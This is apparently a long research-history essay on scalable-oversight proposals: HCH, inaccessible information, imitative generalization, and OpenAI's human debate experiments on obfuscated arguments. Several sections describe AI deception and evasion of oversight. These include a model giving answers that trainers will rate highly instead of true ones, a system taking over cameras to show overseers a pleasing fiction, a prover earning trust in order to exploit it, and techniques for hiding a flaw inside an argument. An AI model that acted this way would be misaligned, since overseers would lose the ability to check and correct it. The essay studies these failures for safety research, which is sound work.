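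Perfect search is a huge advantage, because the overseer gets the most important consideration without having to look for it. But the overseer still has to put that consideration into words, and a perfect search for convincing arguments may find one that is wrong. Christiano didn't think any of his idealised overseers would be universal if people could see arbitrary inputs. He pictured restricting the inputs, as in meta-execution, and thought even that might not be secure enough.

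He expected a practical overseer to be universal only if its idealised version was. He didn't think any of the practical designs he listed were plausible without further ideas, so he focused on the idealised case.

### The hard cases for HCH

Christiano tested the idea on computations that resemble machine learning. C searches through many programs until it finds one, f, that correctly answers a set of past questions, and then uses f on new ones. f's record gives people reason to trust it, so HCH can't ignore what f implies. How hard it is for HCH to account for those implications depends on how f works.

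Suppose f reasons by deduction, drawing short chains of conclusions from facts and axioms, such as the axiom that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. HCH can follow the same steps and check how well the axioms explain the past answers. If they do so well, they become more probable by Bayes' rule, and HCH comes to trust them. It can then use them on new questions and reach every conclusion that f would. Christiano thought HCH could probably handle this case.

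**Physical modelling.** If f answers questions by simulating a physical situation, HCH can learn to trust the simulation in the same way, but has to work out what the simulation means. In the extreme case, f simulates a room with Alice and Bob in it, atom by atom. The simulation contains a great deal of information about them, but only as positions of atoms.

To recover it, HCH would search for what Christiano called a bridging hypothesis, a rule connecting facts about atoms with facts about people. HCH would have reason to believe a rule that explained further facts about Alice and Bob. Christiano hoped that finding this rule wouldn't be much harder than finding the physics, because physics selected for answering questions about people must already encode part of the connection. He didn't estimate how difficult the search would be.

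**Alien reasoning.** Other methods may work well without resembling anything people do. Christiano made up an example in which f forecasts whether the stock market will rise today by filling in a large table of numbers. Each row and its matching column represent a yes-or-no fact about the world, with row 0 representing a rise in the market. The number in row i and column j is the probability that facts i and j are both true. But f contains no labels for which fact each row represents.

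The numbers have to obey certain rules. For instance, if fact i is known to be true, the probability that i and j are both true equals the probability of j. Among the tables that obey the rules, f picks the one with the highest log determinant. It then returns the entry in row 0 and column 0 as its forecast.

HCH can easily learn that the forecasts are good. The rest of the table may also contain accurate beliefs about the world, but HCH has to work out what the rows stand for and whether to trust them. If the rules make sense under a certain reading of the rows and the forecasts come out right, HCH could treat these facts as separate coincidences, or it could explain both by supposing that, under this reading, the real world tends to match tables with a high score. Christiano hoped the second explanation would be simpler, and that it would be simpler exactly when people would believe it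 on reflection. He called the discussion "pretty speculative", partly because he had no formal account of Bayesian reasoning to apply here.

**Deliberation.** A process f might design a new reasoning process g and use it with hardly any testing, just as a programmer may trust new code because they understand how it works. HCH can't rely on g's record, because g has none. But if HCH already knows what f knows, it also knows why f expects g to work, and can use that as a starting point for understanding g. Christiano was tentatively optimistic about this case. He was much more worried about opaque computations that just work, as in the physical and alien cases.

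One reader asked whether HCH could match a theorem-proving program that reasoned like the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, whose intuitions seem impossible to reproduce by explicit verbal steps. Christiano replied that a universal overseer may rely on an intuition because it works. If people have proved many of the program's past claims, HCH can trust the next one. The problem is harder when the program's inner workings involve facts that those checks don't cover. In the worst case, the program states true theorems as part of a plan to earn trust and exploit it later. Its record would be perfect, so HCH would have to discover the plan some other way.

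In another objection, a commenter guessed that HCH would have to reverse-engineer the program, and saw no reason why this should take only k times the resources the program itself uses. Christiano wrote that the overseer needs to know what facts the model has learned, which is less than understanding everything the model does. That reduces the work, but doesn't show that a constant multiple is enough.

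### The objection from insight

Dai had raised a similar doubt in 2018, but about people. A person may think about a problem for hours or years before a solution suddenly comes to mind. Dai guessed that the person spends that time building and testing ways of thinking about the problem, and using them to guide a search. People can't observe most of this process in themselves, so it isn't clear how they could break it into sub-questions.

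Christiano grouped this with the translation example, as a human skill he wasn't promising to copy. Dai then changed the argument to avoid that reply, arguing that reinforcement learning will presumably solve problems that need insight one day, and will do so without copying people. Christiano wanted amplification to compete with reinforcement learning, so amplification would need some source of insight too.

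Christiano answered by comparing amplification with AlphaZero, a program that teaches itself board games. AlphaZero can't explore every line of play, so it explores a few and trains a network to imitate the results. The network then lets it search more deeply. Amplification could discover rules of thumb in the same way, without anybody introspecting. He thought the hard part was doing this without introducing dangerous optimisation.

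Saunders gave the example of finding a string of zeros and ones that passes some test. Each extra digit doubles the number of possible strings. The system can begin with short strings and learn which parts of the search to skip. This makes it feasible to search somewhat longer strings, and the process repeats.

Dai replied with a rule that the team couldn't reuse. Suppose the test depends on a second string, t, and the model learns that the first digit of the answer is almost always the parity of t, meaning whether t contains an odd or even number of ones. To find a longer string, the person asks one copy of the model to search the strings that begin with 0 and another to search those that begin with 1. The rule only predicts the first digit, which the person has already fixed, so each copy has to search all the remaining possibilities without its help. The person has no way to get at the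 rule, even though the model has learned it.

Saunders suggested first asking the model how likely each search is to succeed. A model that had learned the parity rule could identify the more promising half for the team to search first. This would shorten the average search but not the worst case. Dai objected that this works only for rules of a certain form. A model might instead learn to run some procedure on t and try the resulting guesses in order.

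Saunders thought the system might not need every rule, as long as it learned enough of them to keep going. Or the model might learn to run the same procedure on longer strings. He wasn't sure this fully solved the problem, and he acknowledged that an unaligned system might sometimes directly solve a task that an aligned system of similar ability couldn't. The comparison with AlphaZero answers the original objection, because nobody has to introspect, but it doesn't address the parity example, where the trained model contains knowledge that the team can't use.

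### The inaccessible-information story

Christiano (2020), in *Inaccessible Information*, used this difficulty to argue that amplification and debate are not complete solutions. For example, a model that predicts very well what Alice will say next may have built up a detailed picture of what she is thinking to do so. Developers can check its predictions against what she says, but they can't check a statement about her thoughts in the same way.

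Christiano informally defines information as accessible if developers can check it using other accessible information, or if the simplest model that gives the checkable answers would also get the uncheckable ones right. For example, a model trained to predict the next day might also be able to predict the next month. All other information is inaccessible. It is easier to check what a bank statement shows than how much money is really in the account. Similarly, a judge who can tell whether an argument is convincing may be unable to tell whether it is correct.

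Alex Flint, in *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, imagined a world with machine learning but without Newtonian mechanics. Developers there might train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions and get accurate predictions for many days ahead. They could check every prediction without learning any laws of motion.

Suppose developers now train the model to answer the question "Is Alice happy?" It might learn to describe its internal representation of her mind, or it might learn to predict which answer its trainers will rate most highly. Christiano called the second behavior the instrumental policy. Both behaviors produce true answers when the trainers can check them. When they can't, the instrumental policy produces whatever answer sounds most believable.

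Christiano feared that the instrumental policy would be easier to learn than honest reporting. The model already predicts what people do, so it only has to swap one question for another. To report honestly, it needs extra machinery for translating its picture of Alice into words. A weak model might predict its trainers badly and do poorly with the instrumental policy, but a strong one should score at least as well as an honest model, and better if the truth sometimes looked slightly wrong to people.

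Christiano expected people who relied only on accessible information to lose to AI systems that also used inaccessible information. He compared using only what developers can check to running a company entirely on experiments with easily measured results. The company would use up everything it didn't measure, including code quality and customer goodwill. A dangerous system needs only one accessible long-term goal that benefits from gaining influence, while a system that helps people needs information about whether their situation is actually good.

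In 2021 Christiano gave the argument as a concrete failure story:

1. An AI system watches a great many videos, and gradient descent finds a model of the physical world that predicts them.
2. The model also covers events off screen, such as what code is running on a computer that no camera shows. Its predictions are economically valuable and have no close substitute.
3. Finding the model took far more computation than the system can do when it answers a question, and produced too many intermediate results to store in the network. Developers therefore can't divide the search among assistants or have debaters go through it.
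4. If the developers refuse to rely on the model, they fall behind their competitors. If they do rely on it, the system may find a plan in which computers out of view take control of the cameras and show a pleasing fiction. The overseers approve the plan because they see only the pictures.

Adding more helpers doesn't solve the problem, because they cannot get the off-screen information. Debate fails in the same way if neither debater can produce that information. The story also undermines the hope that a corrigible system could keep its users in a good position while it learned their values. Christiano agreed with Dai that whether a position is good may itself be inaccessible.

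He concluded that amplification and debate were unlikely to be enough on their own. He still considered iterated amplification by far the best concrete strategy to scale up, and said he hadn't become more pessimistic about it. He knew of no other approach that made progress on the problem, at least in theory.

Christiano listed several possible responses. One was to favor models that need less computation, since plain reporting should need slightly less than the instrumental policy, which has to work out the truth and then decide what to say. But favoring these models over simpler ones might make the system less competitive. Researchers might also learn enough about a network's inner workings to tell the two policies apart, though Christiano knew of no concrete proposal for doing so. One commenter thought that any method for getting at the information would either open a new line of attack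 or reduce performance.

The story depends heavily on competition. In 2022, *Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA* pointed out that the only counterexample to debate and amplification in the report on eliciting latent knowledge is that they seem to need too much computation to compete with unaligned AI. The post also questioned whether competitiveness would matter much in the report's example of an AI system guarding a vault. The objection is fair for a single vault, whose owner might accept a slower system, but it is weaker for companies or governments whose rivals use every advantage they can get.

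A direct test would need a model that had learned something from data that a well-equipped team couldn't work out by decomposition. The experimenters would also need a separate way to know the truth. Asking people to find a secret hidden in a model would only resemble the story, which is about knowledge that nobody has ever put into words, because whoever chose the secret could write it down.

### Imitative generalization

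Christiano proposed to fix this by searching for knowledge in a form people can use, instead of training an opaque model and questioning it afterwards. He first called the idea "learning the prior". Beth Barnes, who worked on it with him at OpenAI, explained a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021).

Her example is a set of photographs of dogs labelled by breed, in which every husky happens to be standing on snow. Developers want to label a second set, in which some huskies are on grass. A network trained on the first set may learn that any picture with a lot of white in the lower half shows a husky. That rule fits the labelled photographs perfectly but fails on the new ones. The human labellers don't know the breeds either, but they would find it much more plausible that "husky" refers to a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf.

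Imitative generalization uses that human sense of what is plausible. The system searches for a set of written instructions, z, that gets the highest value of

log P<sub>H</sub>(z) + Σ log P<sub>H</sub>(y | x, z).

P<sub>H</sub>(z) is how plausible a person finds the instructions z before seeing the data. P<sub>H</sub>(y | x, z) is how likely the person thinks label y is for photograph x, given the instructions. The sum runs over all the labelled photographs. The calculation is a Bayesian update with human judgements in place of the network's built-in preferences. The rule about white pixels would score well on the sum but badly on the first term.

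People cannot judge every candidate, so the developers train models to imitate these judgements. They collect new human judgements as the search continues, so that the cases the models judge stay similar to the ones they were trained on. Once the search has found the best instructions, people use them to label a sample of the new photographs, and another model learns to imitate those labels. This model trains on the same kind of photograph it will later label, so it doesn't have to generalize from photographs with snow to photographs with grass.

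Imitative generalization differs from asking a model for a prediction and an explanation, then penalising suspicious-sounding explanations. With that approach, a model could make its prediction one way and explain it another. In imitative generalization, people make the predictions from z, so z has to contain whatever the predictions depend on. In the inaccessible-information story, people might then learn enough about the world to answer questions about off-screen events themselves.

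The main difficulty is writing z. A text that held everything a vision model knows would be extremely long, and a computer can't easily improve text in small steps the way gradient descent improves a network. Barnes suggested that amplification or debate could help people consult a text too long to read. She was more worried that some knowledge can't reasonably be put into words at all, and gave protein folding as an example.

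Alternatively, z could be a neural network with notes explaining what its parts do, such as a note that a certain neuron detects dogs' ears. People could then run the network without following every calculation, much as a blind person could label photographs using reliable detectors for ears, tails and fur. But somebody has to make sure the notes are true. A snow detector labelled "husky detector" would work just as well as a real one on the first set of photographs. A person might notice that it ignored ears and fur, and reject the label as implausible. If the network had learned something unfamiliar, though, people might not know what a plausible note looked like.

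Barnes said imitative generalization had enough serious open questions to be "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". It would avoid having to take the original search apart, as long as everything a competitive model knows can be put in a form people can use. Neither she nor Christiano had shown that such a form exists, and Christiano soon gave a failure story for this proposal too.

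## Obfuscated arguments: a failure found in human debates, 2018 to 2020

Debate can fail when people have knowledge they can't lay out as an argument, as in the inaccessible-information story. It can also fail when every step of an argument is in plain language, because the argument may contain a mistake that neither debater can find. Barnes, Christiano and their colleagues at OpenAI found this problem in 2019 and 2020 while testing debate with people in place of AI models. The result disappointed them because the theory of debate had led them to expect much more.

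### The hope from complexity theory

Irving and colleagues had supported debate in 2018 with an analogy to complexity theory, which sorts questions by how much time or memory a computer needs to answer them. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, so its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer only questions in the class P. If a model proposes an answer and the judge checks it, the judge can settle questions in NP. One such question is whether a large number has a factor in a certain range, because the judge can check a proposed factor by dividing.

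Two debaters who make a polynomial number of statements raise the limit to PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Irving and colleagues gave the example of counting primes. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose Alice says there are 26. She must then say how many are in each half of the range. The true counts are 15 up to 50 and 10 from 51 to 100, so if hers add up to 26, at least one must be false. Bob points to a half with a false count, Alice splits that half in two, and they continue. After about seven rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

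For all numbers of up to 100 digits, the game would take about 330 rounds, although no computer could test that many numbers one by one. The judge only has to do some addition and subtraction, then check one number at the end. Alice's best strategy is to give the true count at the start.

But Bob has to know which half is wrong. He can count the primes up to 50 himself, but not the primes up to a 100-digit number. The proof avoids this difficulty by giving both debaters unlimited computing power. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* compares the original proposal with later work on doubly-efficient debate, which instead requires the honest debater's strategy to be efficient.

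Irving and colleagues knew that the assumption was unrealistic. They didn't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE, and wrote that what matters is how nearly perfect debaters behave. They also described a lie that is hard to locate. If the debaters are simulating a random process, a dishonest debater can choose the random outcomes so that each step is plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely, much like claiming that a coin came up heads a hundred times in a row.

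A year later, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) described misleading arguments that sound plausible and take a long time to refute. A dishonest debater can use them to stall until the judge runs out of patience, so the honest debater has a rebuttal but not enough time to give it.

In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano credited Irving and others with seeing years earlier that perfect play might take more computation than any debater has. They claimed to have added only the observation that people debating in ordinary language can often create this situation on purpose.

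### Debates between people

Language models in 2019 weren't good enough to debate physics, so people debated in their place. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compared the problem to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which encourages lazy and incorrect answers. They wanted rules under which an expert would do best by being right. Developers could then train models under similar rules.

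In each debate, two people who understood a question argued in front of a judge who didn't. One honestly defended the correct answer, while the other defended a worse answer and could use any trick.

At first the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, in statements of up to 350 characters. The researchers planned to show the transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and measure whether the debates made their answers more accurate. The workers tended to rush, but even clever, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate didn't reliably choose the right answer.

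The researchers then set a harder target that was quicker to measure. Judges had to identify the correct answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. The researchers wanted honesty to have a clear and systematic advantage, not just a small statistical benefit.

Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight in water and the air weighs almost nothing. The researchers looked for puzzles that clever judges often got wrong, that the debaters understood thoroughly, and that no single argument could settle. They had trouble with a question about how slinkies behave. Videos showed what happens, but nobody on the team could convincingly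 explain why.

Later they recruited judges through another website, Positly, and again found that many were inattentive or reasoned poorly. They added a screening test. To pass, a judge had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. This selected people who could follow an argument but didn't already know the answer.

The work applied builder-breaker reasoning in practice. The team ran debates until a dishonest debater found a way to win, described the trick as precisely as they could, and added a rule against it. When the rules seemed to work, they planned to try harder questions and outside attackers. Finding a trick that no rule could stop would also be useful, because it would suggest that models with superhuman expertise could fool human evaluators too.

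### Breaking and repairing the rules

The simplest trick was to avoid the question. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still be unaffected if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand what "varying" meant and asked a new question instead. Judges couldn't keep track of which objections had been answered, and debaters often repeated their most convincing points.

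The researchers responded by giving debates a fixed structure. Each debater makes a few short claims supporting an answer and objects to the other side's claims. One disputed claim becomes the topic of the next round. This repeats until the disagreement is very narrow, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

A dishonest debater could still make several true claims that together suggested something false. The honest debater had to choose one claim to attack, but each was true. The researchers therefore added a question to every round about which answer was better, given everything both debaters had said in that round. The honest debater could make this question the next topic and explain why the claims were misleading.

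Judges also had trouble deciding whether a claim was true. A standard example is "The king of France is bald," since France has no king. Under the revised rules, judges instead decide which of two answers to a question is better. Barnes said in an interview on an AI safety podcast (Filan, 2021) that this also helps debaters who are unsure. An answer that admits some doubt can beat a confident one if the confidence isn't justified.

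Ambiguous language was a harder problem. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside it, one debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice together with the air, or only the ice. The debater could claim to have meant only the ice if the opponent denied that the displacement increases, or the ice and the air if the opponent denied that the water would spill over. Neither meaning supports the whole argument, but this is hard to explain in 250 characters to someone who doesn't know physics.

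Barnes told Filan that she first wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need, but the list would have been impossibly long. Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, suggested questioning an earlier version of the debater, and this became the cross-examination rule.

Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy isn't told which part of the argument is now under attack, so it can't pick the most convenient meaning. If it always gives the same answer, the opponent attacks whichever step fails under that meaning. If its answers vary, the opponent can ask several times and show the judge the contradiction.

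The researchers could not save copies of human debaters, so they used substitutes. When a debater gave an unexpected answer, the opponent could go back to the original statement and replay the debate from there. Another option was to bring in a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement.

Cross-examination also strengthened the theoretical result. Without it, a dishonest debater can cheat when a computation runs for an exponential number of steps and uses more memory than a judge can read. The debater describes the contents of memory at the halfway point vaguely, then fills in the details later to suit whichever half the opponent challenges. With cross-examination, the opponent can ask an earlier copy of the debater about any single bit of the memory. The copy's answers can't depend on the later challenge, so if they are consistent, they define one fixed record of the whole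 computation, even though nobody has written it down. The opponent can then find a step where that record is wrong.

Barnes and colleagues had a proof that this raises the limit from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP is the class of questions for which a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. Such a proof may be exponentially long, and the judge would see at most a tiny part of it. Their proof of the NEXP result also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

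Each round produces several disputed claims, and someone has to choose which one to pursue. The judge doesn't know which claim is false. If the system picks a debater at random to choose, the dishonest debater can keep returning to the same question, and the debate may never reach anything the judge can decide.

The researchers dealt with this by making debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the topic. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can do this several times and win all the points back by exposing the mistake, but a dishonest debater whose opponent has made no mistake can't recover them. If neither debater is willing to give up points, the debate ends.

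Debaters are often unsure, so they need to be able to give probabilities. Suppose the honest debater says a claim has a 98% chance of being true, while the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If 98% is right, the claim will turn out to be true 98% of the time, and whenever it does, the overconfident debater will look better. Debaters who only try to win as often as possible will therefore learn to exaggerate.

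The repair is to score debaters by the probability they gave to what turned out to be true, using a rule that rewards accurate probabilities on average. With a logarithmic score, the exaggeration gains about 0.02 points if the claim is true and loses about 5.3 points if it is false, so it lowers the expected score even when the claim has only a 2% chance of being false.

The final adjustment dealt with claims that depend on each other. Suppose the dishonest debater makes two claims, and the honest debater is sure that they can't both be true but doesn't know which is false. Giving each claim a 50% chance of being true, as if they were independent, would imply a 25% chance that both are true. The revised rules let the honest debater say that the first claim has a 50% chance of being true, and that the second has no chance of being true if the first is.

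This lets the honest debater say that the other side must have made a mistake somewhere, but it doesn't help anyone find the mistake, which is much harder to find among a thousand claims.

### Arguments with a mistake nobody can find

An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion that fails because of a few flawed steps, which neither debater can locate. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false, perhaps from a separate proof, but can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

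Barnes and colleagues had already noticed an example in 2019, when Barnes played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. She knew that without friction or other energy losses, the water had to go equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue for one pipe using Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. The principle seemed to show that the pressure was higher in that pipe, which should make its water squirt farther.

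Barnes believed each of these steps. She was fairly sure the conclusion was wrong, but when she argued for the honest side, she couldn't say where the mistake was.

In this case the perpetual motion argument might persuade a judge because it is simpler. The researchers didn't want to rely on that, because they couldn't expect a judge who knows little about a subject to weigh two large arguments against each other.

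Barnes and Christiano then described a general way to construct such arguments. The dishonest debater looks for a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if their answer is wrong. The claim should sound like something an honest person would say and be strong enough to help prove the answer. The debater then argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer. If the opponent challenges either part, the debater defends that part in the same way.

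They showed how this works in formal logic. Let F be the false conclusion, and let A be a statement with a 50% chance of being true. The dishonest debater claims that A is true and that A ⇒ F, meaning "if A, then F". Such a statement is false only if its first part is true and its second is false. Since F is false, A ⇒ F is false exactly when A is true. So exactly one of the debater's two claims is false, but neither debater knows which.

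In the second round, the debater picks two more 50% statements, B and C. To defend A, they claim:

- B ⇒ A
- (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A

To defend A ⇒ F, they claim:

- C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Again, exactly one of the four claims is false:

| Facts | The only false claim |
| --- | --- |
| A is false and B is true | B ⇒ A |
| A is false and B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| A is true and C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
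| A is true and C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

The odd-looking second claim in each pair keeps the number of mistakes from growing. If the debater defended A by claiming B and B ⇒ A, and A was true but B was false, they would have added an unnecessary false claim. With the longer form, both claims supporting a true statement are always true.

After d rounds there are 2<sup>d</sup> claims, exactly one of which is false, so ten rounds produce 1,024 claims. A judge who checks 50 of them at random has about a 5% chance of finding the false one. A debater who follows a single path and guesses at each split has about a 0.1% chance. To go straight to the mistake, the debater would have to know whether A is true, then whether B or C is true, and so on for ten facts, but the dishonest debater has chosen statements whose truth neither side knows.

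The prime-counting game has the same weakness if the debaters can only estimate the counts for medium-length ranges. In the case Barnes and colleagues considered, both debaters know the exact total for a long range and can count short ranges exactly. Suppose Alice claims eight primes too many for the long range. She estimates the count for each half and adds about four to each. In the next round she adds about two, then one, and soon the exaggeration is smaller than the error in her estimates. Bob doesn't know which half to challenge, and whichever he picks, about half of the remaining extra primes are in the other. By the time the range is short enough to count exactly, Alice's claim about it is probably correct.

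### The RSA-2048 example

Barnes and Christiano also gave an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number with two very large prime factors that nobody has found. The honest debater says the number has factors, shows that it fails a standard primality test, and proves that the test works.

The dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 has no prime factors. They split this into two claims, that there are no prime factors below some number X and none above it, and choose X so that the two claims seem equally likely to be false. The honest debater knows that at least one is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which claims to challenge could factor RSA-2048.

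The dishonest debater can also say that the honest proof must contain a mistake but that they don't know where. The debaters can break both arguments into smaller and smaller steps, but almost every step that anyone checks will be correct.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could probably convince a judge that finding a mistake in the proof is much easier than factoring the number. If nobody finds a mistake in the proof, that is good evidence that there isn't one, whereas failing to find a factor shows very little. They used the example because it is simple, and thought the arguments from their physics debates were harder to recognise. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) used factoring to state the same problem formally, and then proposed a new set of rules.

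### Why the judge can't tell

One debater tells the judge that a long argument is very unlikely to contain a serious mistake, and the other says it probably contains one. Every step the judge checks is correct if the argument is honest, but nearly every step is also correct if it is obfuscated.

Suppose the judge initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be honest or obfuscated, then checks 50 of its 1,024 steps and finds no flaw. An honest argument would always pass this check, and an obfuscated one would pass about 95% of the time. The judge should now be about 51% confident that the argument is honest, barely more than the 50% before checking.

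Barnes and Christiano looked for other ways to identify obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument isn't the real reason anyone believes its conclusion, but this doesn't distinguish it from an honest one, because honest debaters also have to give arguments that differ from how they reached their answers. A physicist, for example, may have used intuitions and shortcuts, and must either justify them to the judge or spell everything out.

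Many honest arguments, like obfuscated ones, are long and can fail because of a single mistake. The researchers started to write out honest arguments for two physics problems. One already had about 30 parts when it was less than half finished. The debaters' biggest disagreement about any individual claim was between almost 100% and 96%, and the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to ask. In the other argument, the honest debater would probably have lost on one of the points and had to go back and restructure that part.

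The honest debater could still win by convincing the judge that the opponent could find a mistake if there was one. The absence of a specific objection would then count as evidence. But the debater may not know whether this is true, or may know it only from experience that they can't explain. Barnes told Filan that some of the arguments about mechanics looked suspicious to her, because she felt that reasoning about energy is usually simpler than reasoning about forces. She wouldn't have such a feeling about quantum physics, and a judge who had never studied mechanics wouldn't share her feeling about energy and forces.

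### From NEXP to MA

The researchers had always expected debaters to have limited computing power, but hoped that a model might have internal concepts that let it solve problems whose full explanation would be exponentially long. The debaters would explain only the parts that mattered, and the judge would check those. Barnes and Christiano now called this hope "overly optimistic". Concepts that let a model answer a question quickly may not help it find the mistake in somebody else's argument, because that argument can be organised quite differently.

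They concluded that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, people can trust only the answers to problems in a much smaller class called MA, short for Merlin-Arthur. Merlin gives Arthur a proof, and Arthur, who doesn't trust him, checks it in polynomial time using random choices. The proof must be short enough for Arthur to check, whereas the full argument for a problem in PSPACE or NEXP may be exponentially long.

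This removes much of the reason for having a debate. If the developers can check enough steps to be confident that an argument has no mistake, the debaters can write out the whole argument, and a model trained to imitate a human checker can go through it line by line.

Debate might still let people verify arguments that are too large for them to understand unaided. It would work if the argument was small compared with the computation used in training, or robust enough that a few mistakes wouldn't matter. But Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. Experts are often right to be 90% confident in something, but they can much less often justify that confidence with a written argument that a layperson can check at every step.

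### The same problem in amplification

Amplification has no dishonest debater, but like debate, it answers a question by breaking it into smaller ones. When a reader asked how the problem would affect amplification, the short answer was that a decomposition might include questions the model doesn't know how to answer.

For example, suppose a person asks whether RSA-2048 has any factors and splits the question into many ranges. A copy of the model searches each range, finds no factors, and answers that there probably aren't any in that range. Almost every answer is correct, but if the person takes them at face value and combines them, the final answer is wrong. The person can't always tell this apart from a good decomposition with a correct answer without unpacking the whole tree of questions.

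An honest person wouldn't choose this decomposition to deceive anyone, and might notice that the model was only guessing. So the problem is less pressing when careful people write the sub-questions than when a model has learned to win debates. The planned post on amplification was supposed to say more, but a reader who later searched for it couldn't find it. The reader also asked whether this was the main reason interest in amplification had declined.

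### Replies and evidence

One reader suggested that the honest debater should respond to an obfuscated argument by starting a new debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. The researchers agreed that this was the obvious next thing to try, but worried that the honest debater's reasons might again be hard to defend. For example, a physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may feel that an approach is needlessly messy, but that feeling comes from patterns in experience, and debate is bad at checking this kind of knowledge. Imitative generalization was partly an attempt to address this weakness.

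Another reader proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments before the debate starts, in language the judge can understand. They could then quote from each other's text and demand support for any statement that lacked it. The researchers said that this would work and was close to how they would run debates in practice. But it works only if the argument is short enough to write out, a limit they had hoped to get past. It therefore reaches MA and not PSPACE.

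The evidence that obfuscated arguments are a common problem is fairly thin. Barnes and Christiano published worked examples for three physics problems, about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They said they could construct such arguments for every physics question they had been studying. But these questions were all about physics, and the examples don't show how often such arguments would fool judges.

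A reader asked whether other experts had seen the arguments and tried to find the mistakes. The researchers replied that nobody had tested this systematically, though they would have liked to see it done. This gap is important because an argument is only obfuscated if an equally capable opponent can't find the flaw. In the pipe example, Barnes argued both sides, and another physicist might have spotted the mistake at once.

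In her interview with Filan, Barnes said that she and her collaborators hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" that people can make obfuscated arguments. They had come up with some, looked them over, and felt that someone could become good at making them with practice. She didn't think other people should necessarily be convinced, though she was pessimistic herself. But people may be worse at this than models would be, so a failed attempt by human debaters wouldn't be very reassuring.

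The logic example also supports the failure story, because it shows that a mistake can be arbitrarily hard to find even when each step is simple. A proposal that relies on debaters to find mistakes has to deal with that. The experiments give some reason to think that the problem also occurs in ordinary arguments, where a judge can't reject the dishonest side just for using strange formulas.

By April 2021, Barnes was no longer working on debate. She told Filan that rule changes had probably fixed the problems with ambiguity and with debates that never focused on the real mistake. She didn't think another rule would fix obfuscated arguments, and expected that problem to need a completely different approach.

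## How the objections were weighed, from the 2018 prize to the 2021 rule

Nobody could settle most of these objections by experiment when critics raised them, so researchers had to decide by argument which ones were serious. Christiano explained his standards in 2018, when he offered a prize for the best case against his own approach, and again in 2021, when he published a rule for rejecting a training method. For the prize, critics had to show that nobody would find a way round a problem. Under the 2021 rule, one plausible story of failure is enough to reject a method, but only in its current form.

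### The 2018 prize

In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano offered at least $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach, centred on iterated amplification, was doomed. Anyone could enter by posting a link in the comments by 20 April 2018, and older work was eligible. He would pick one to three favourites and didn't promise that his choices would be defensible. He also said the contest wasn't meant to be fair. He hadn't explained his ideas clearly, so even if they were completely wrong, critics might find it hard to say why.

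He named six obstacles that might make the approach fail. Some important kinds of thinking might be too big to learn safely from a person and impossible to break into smaller parts. Amplification might need a much deeper theory of how thinking works. It might magnify some kinds of error. Corrigibility might be incoherent, too hard to learn, or lost during amplification. People might be unable to guarantee acceptable behaviour in the worst case. Overseers might not understand what a model was doing even if amplification otherwise worked well.

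All the prize money went to criticism of one idea, protecting people from manipulation by showing them very little at a time. Dai won $5,000 for arguing that a system can't safely learn corrigibility from small pieces of a task. Eric Langlois won $3,000 for commenting that meta-execution appears to be Turing complete. Saunders won $2,000 for a post on what developers would have to solve first if each overseer saw only small pieces, which Christiano classed as a clarification rather than a new observation.

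An objection could be correct and still not win the prize. In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong (2018) argued that corrigibility makes no sense without a full understanding of human values, and that a system with that understanding wouldn't need it. Christiano agreed that nobody had defined the concept precisely or had a training method they believed would produce corrigibility. But the lack of a definition doesn't show that no good one exists, and the prize was for that stronger kind of argument.

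### What made an objection count

Christiano already knew that his approach had plenty of possible problems. He was most interested in critics who would argue both sides by raising a problem, trying the natural repairs, and showing that they keep failing. A critic making a convincing argument is trying to establish, in his words, "a universal quantifier over potential solutions", so the argument has to cover every possible repair, including those nobody has proposed yet.

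One reader asked how a critic could show that researchers wouldn't find a way round a problem with no formal definition. If the critic proved that one formal version had no solution, somebody else could suggest a different version that did. Christiano replied that he didn't expect rigour, only informal reasoning that supported the informal conclusion. He doubted that a mathematical proof alone would convince anyone, for the reason the reader had given. He was happy to consider strange situations and adversaries because he wanted a method that would work even under extremely pessimistic assumptions.

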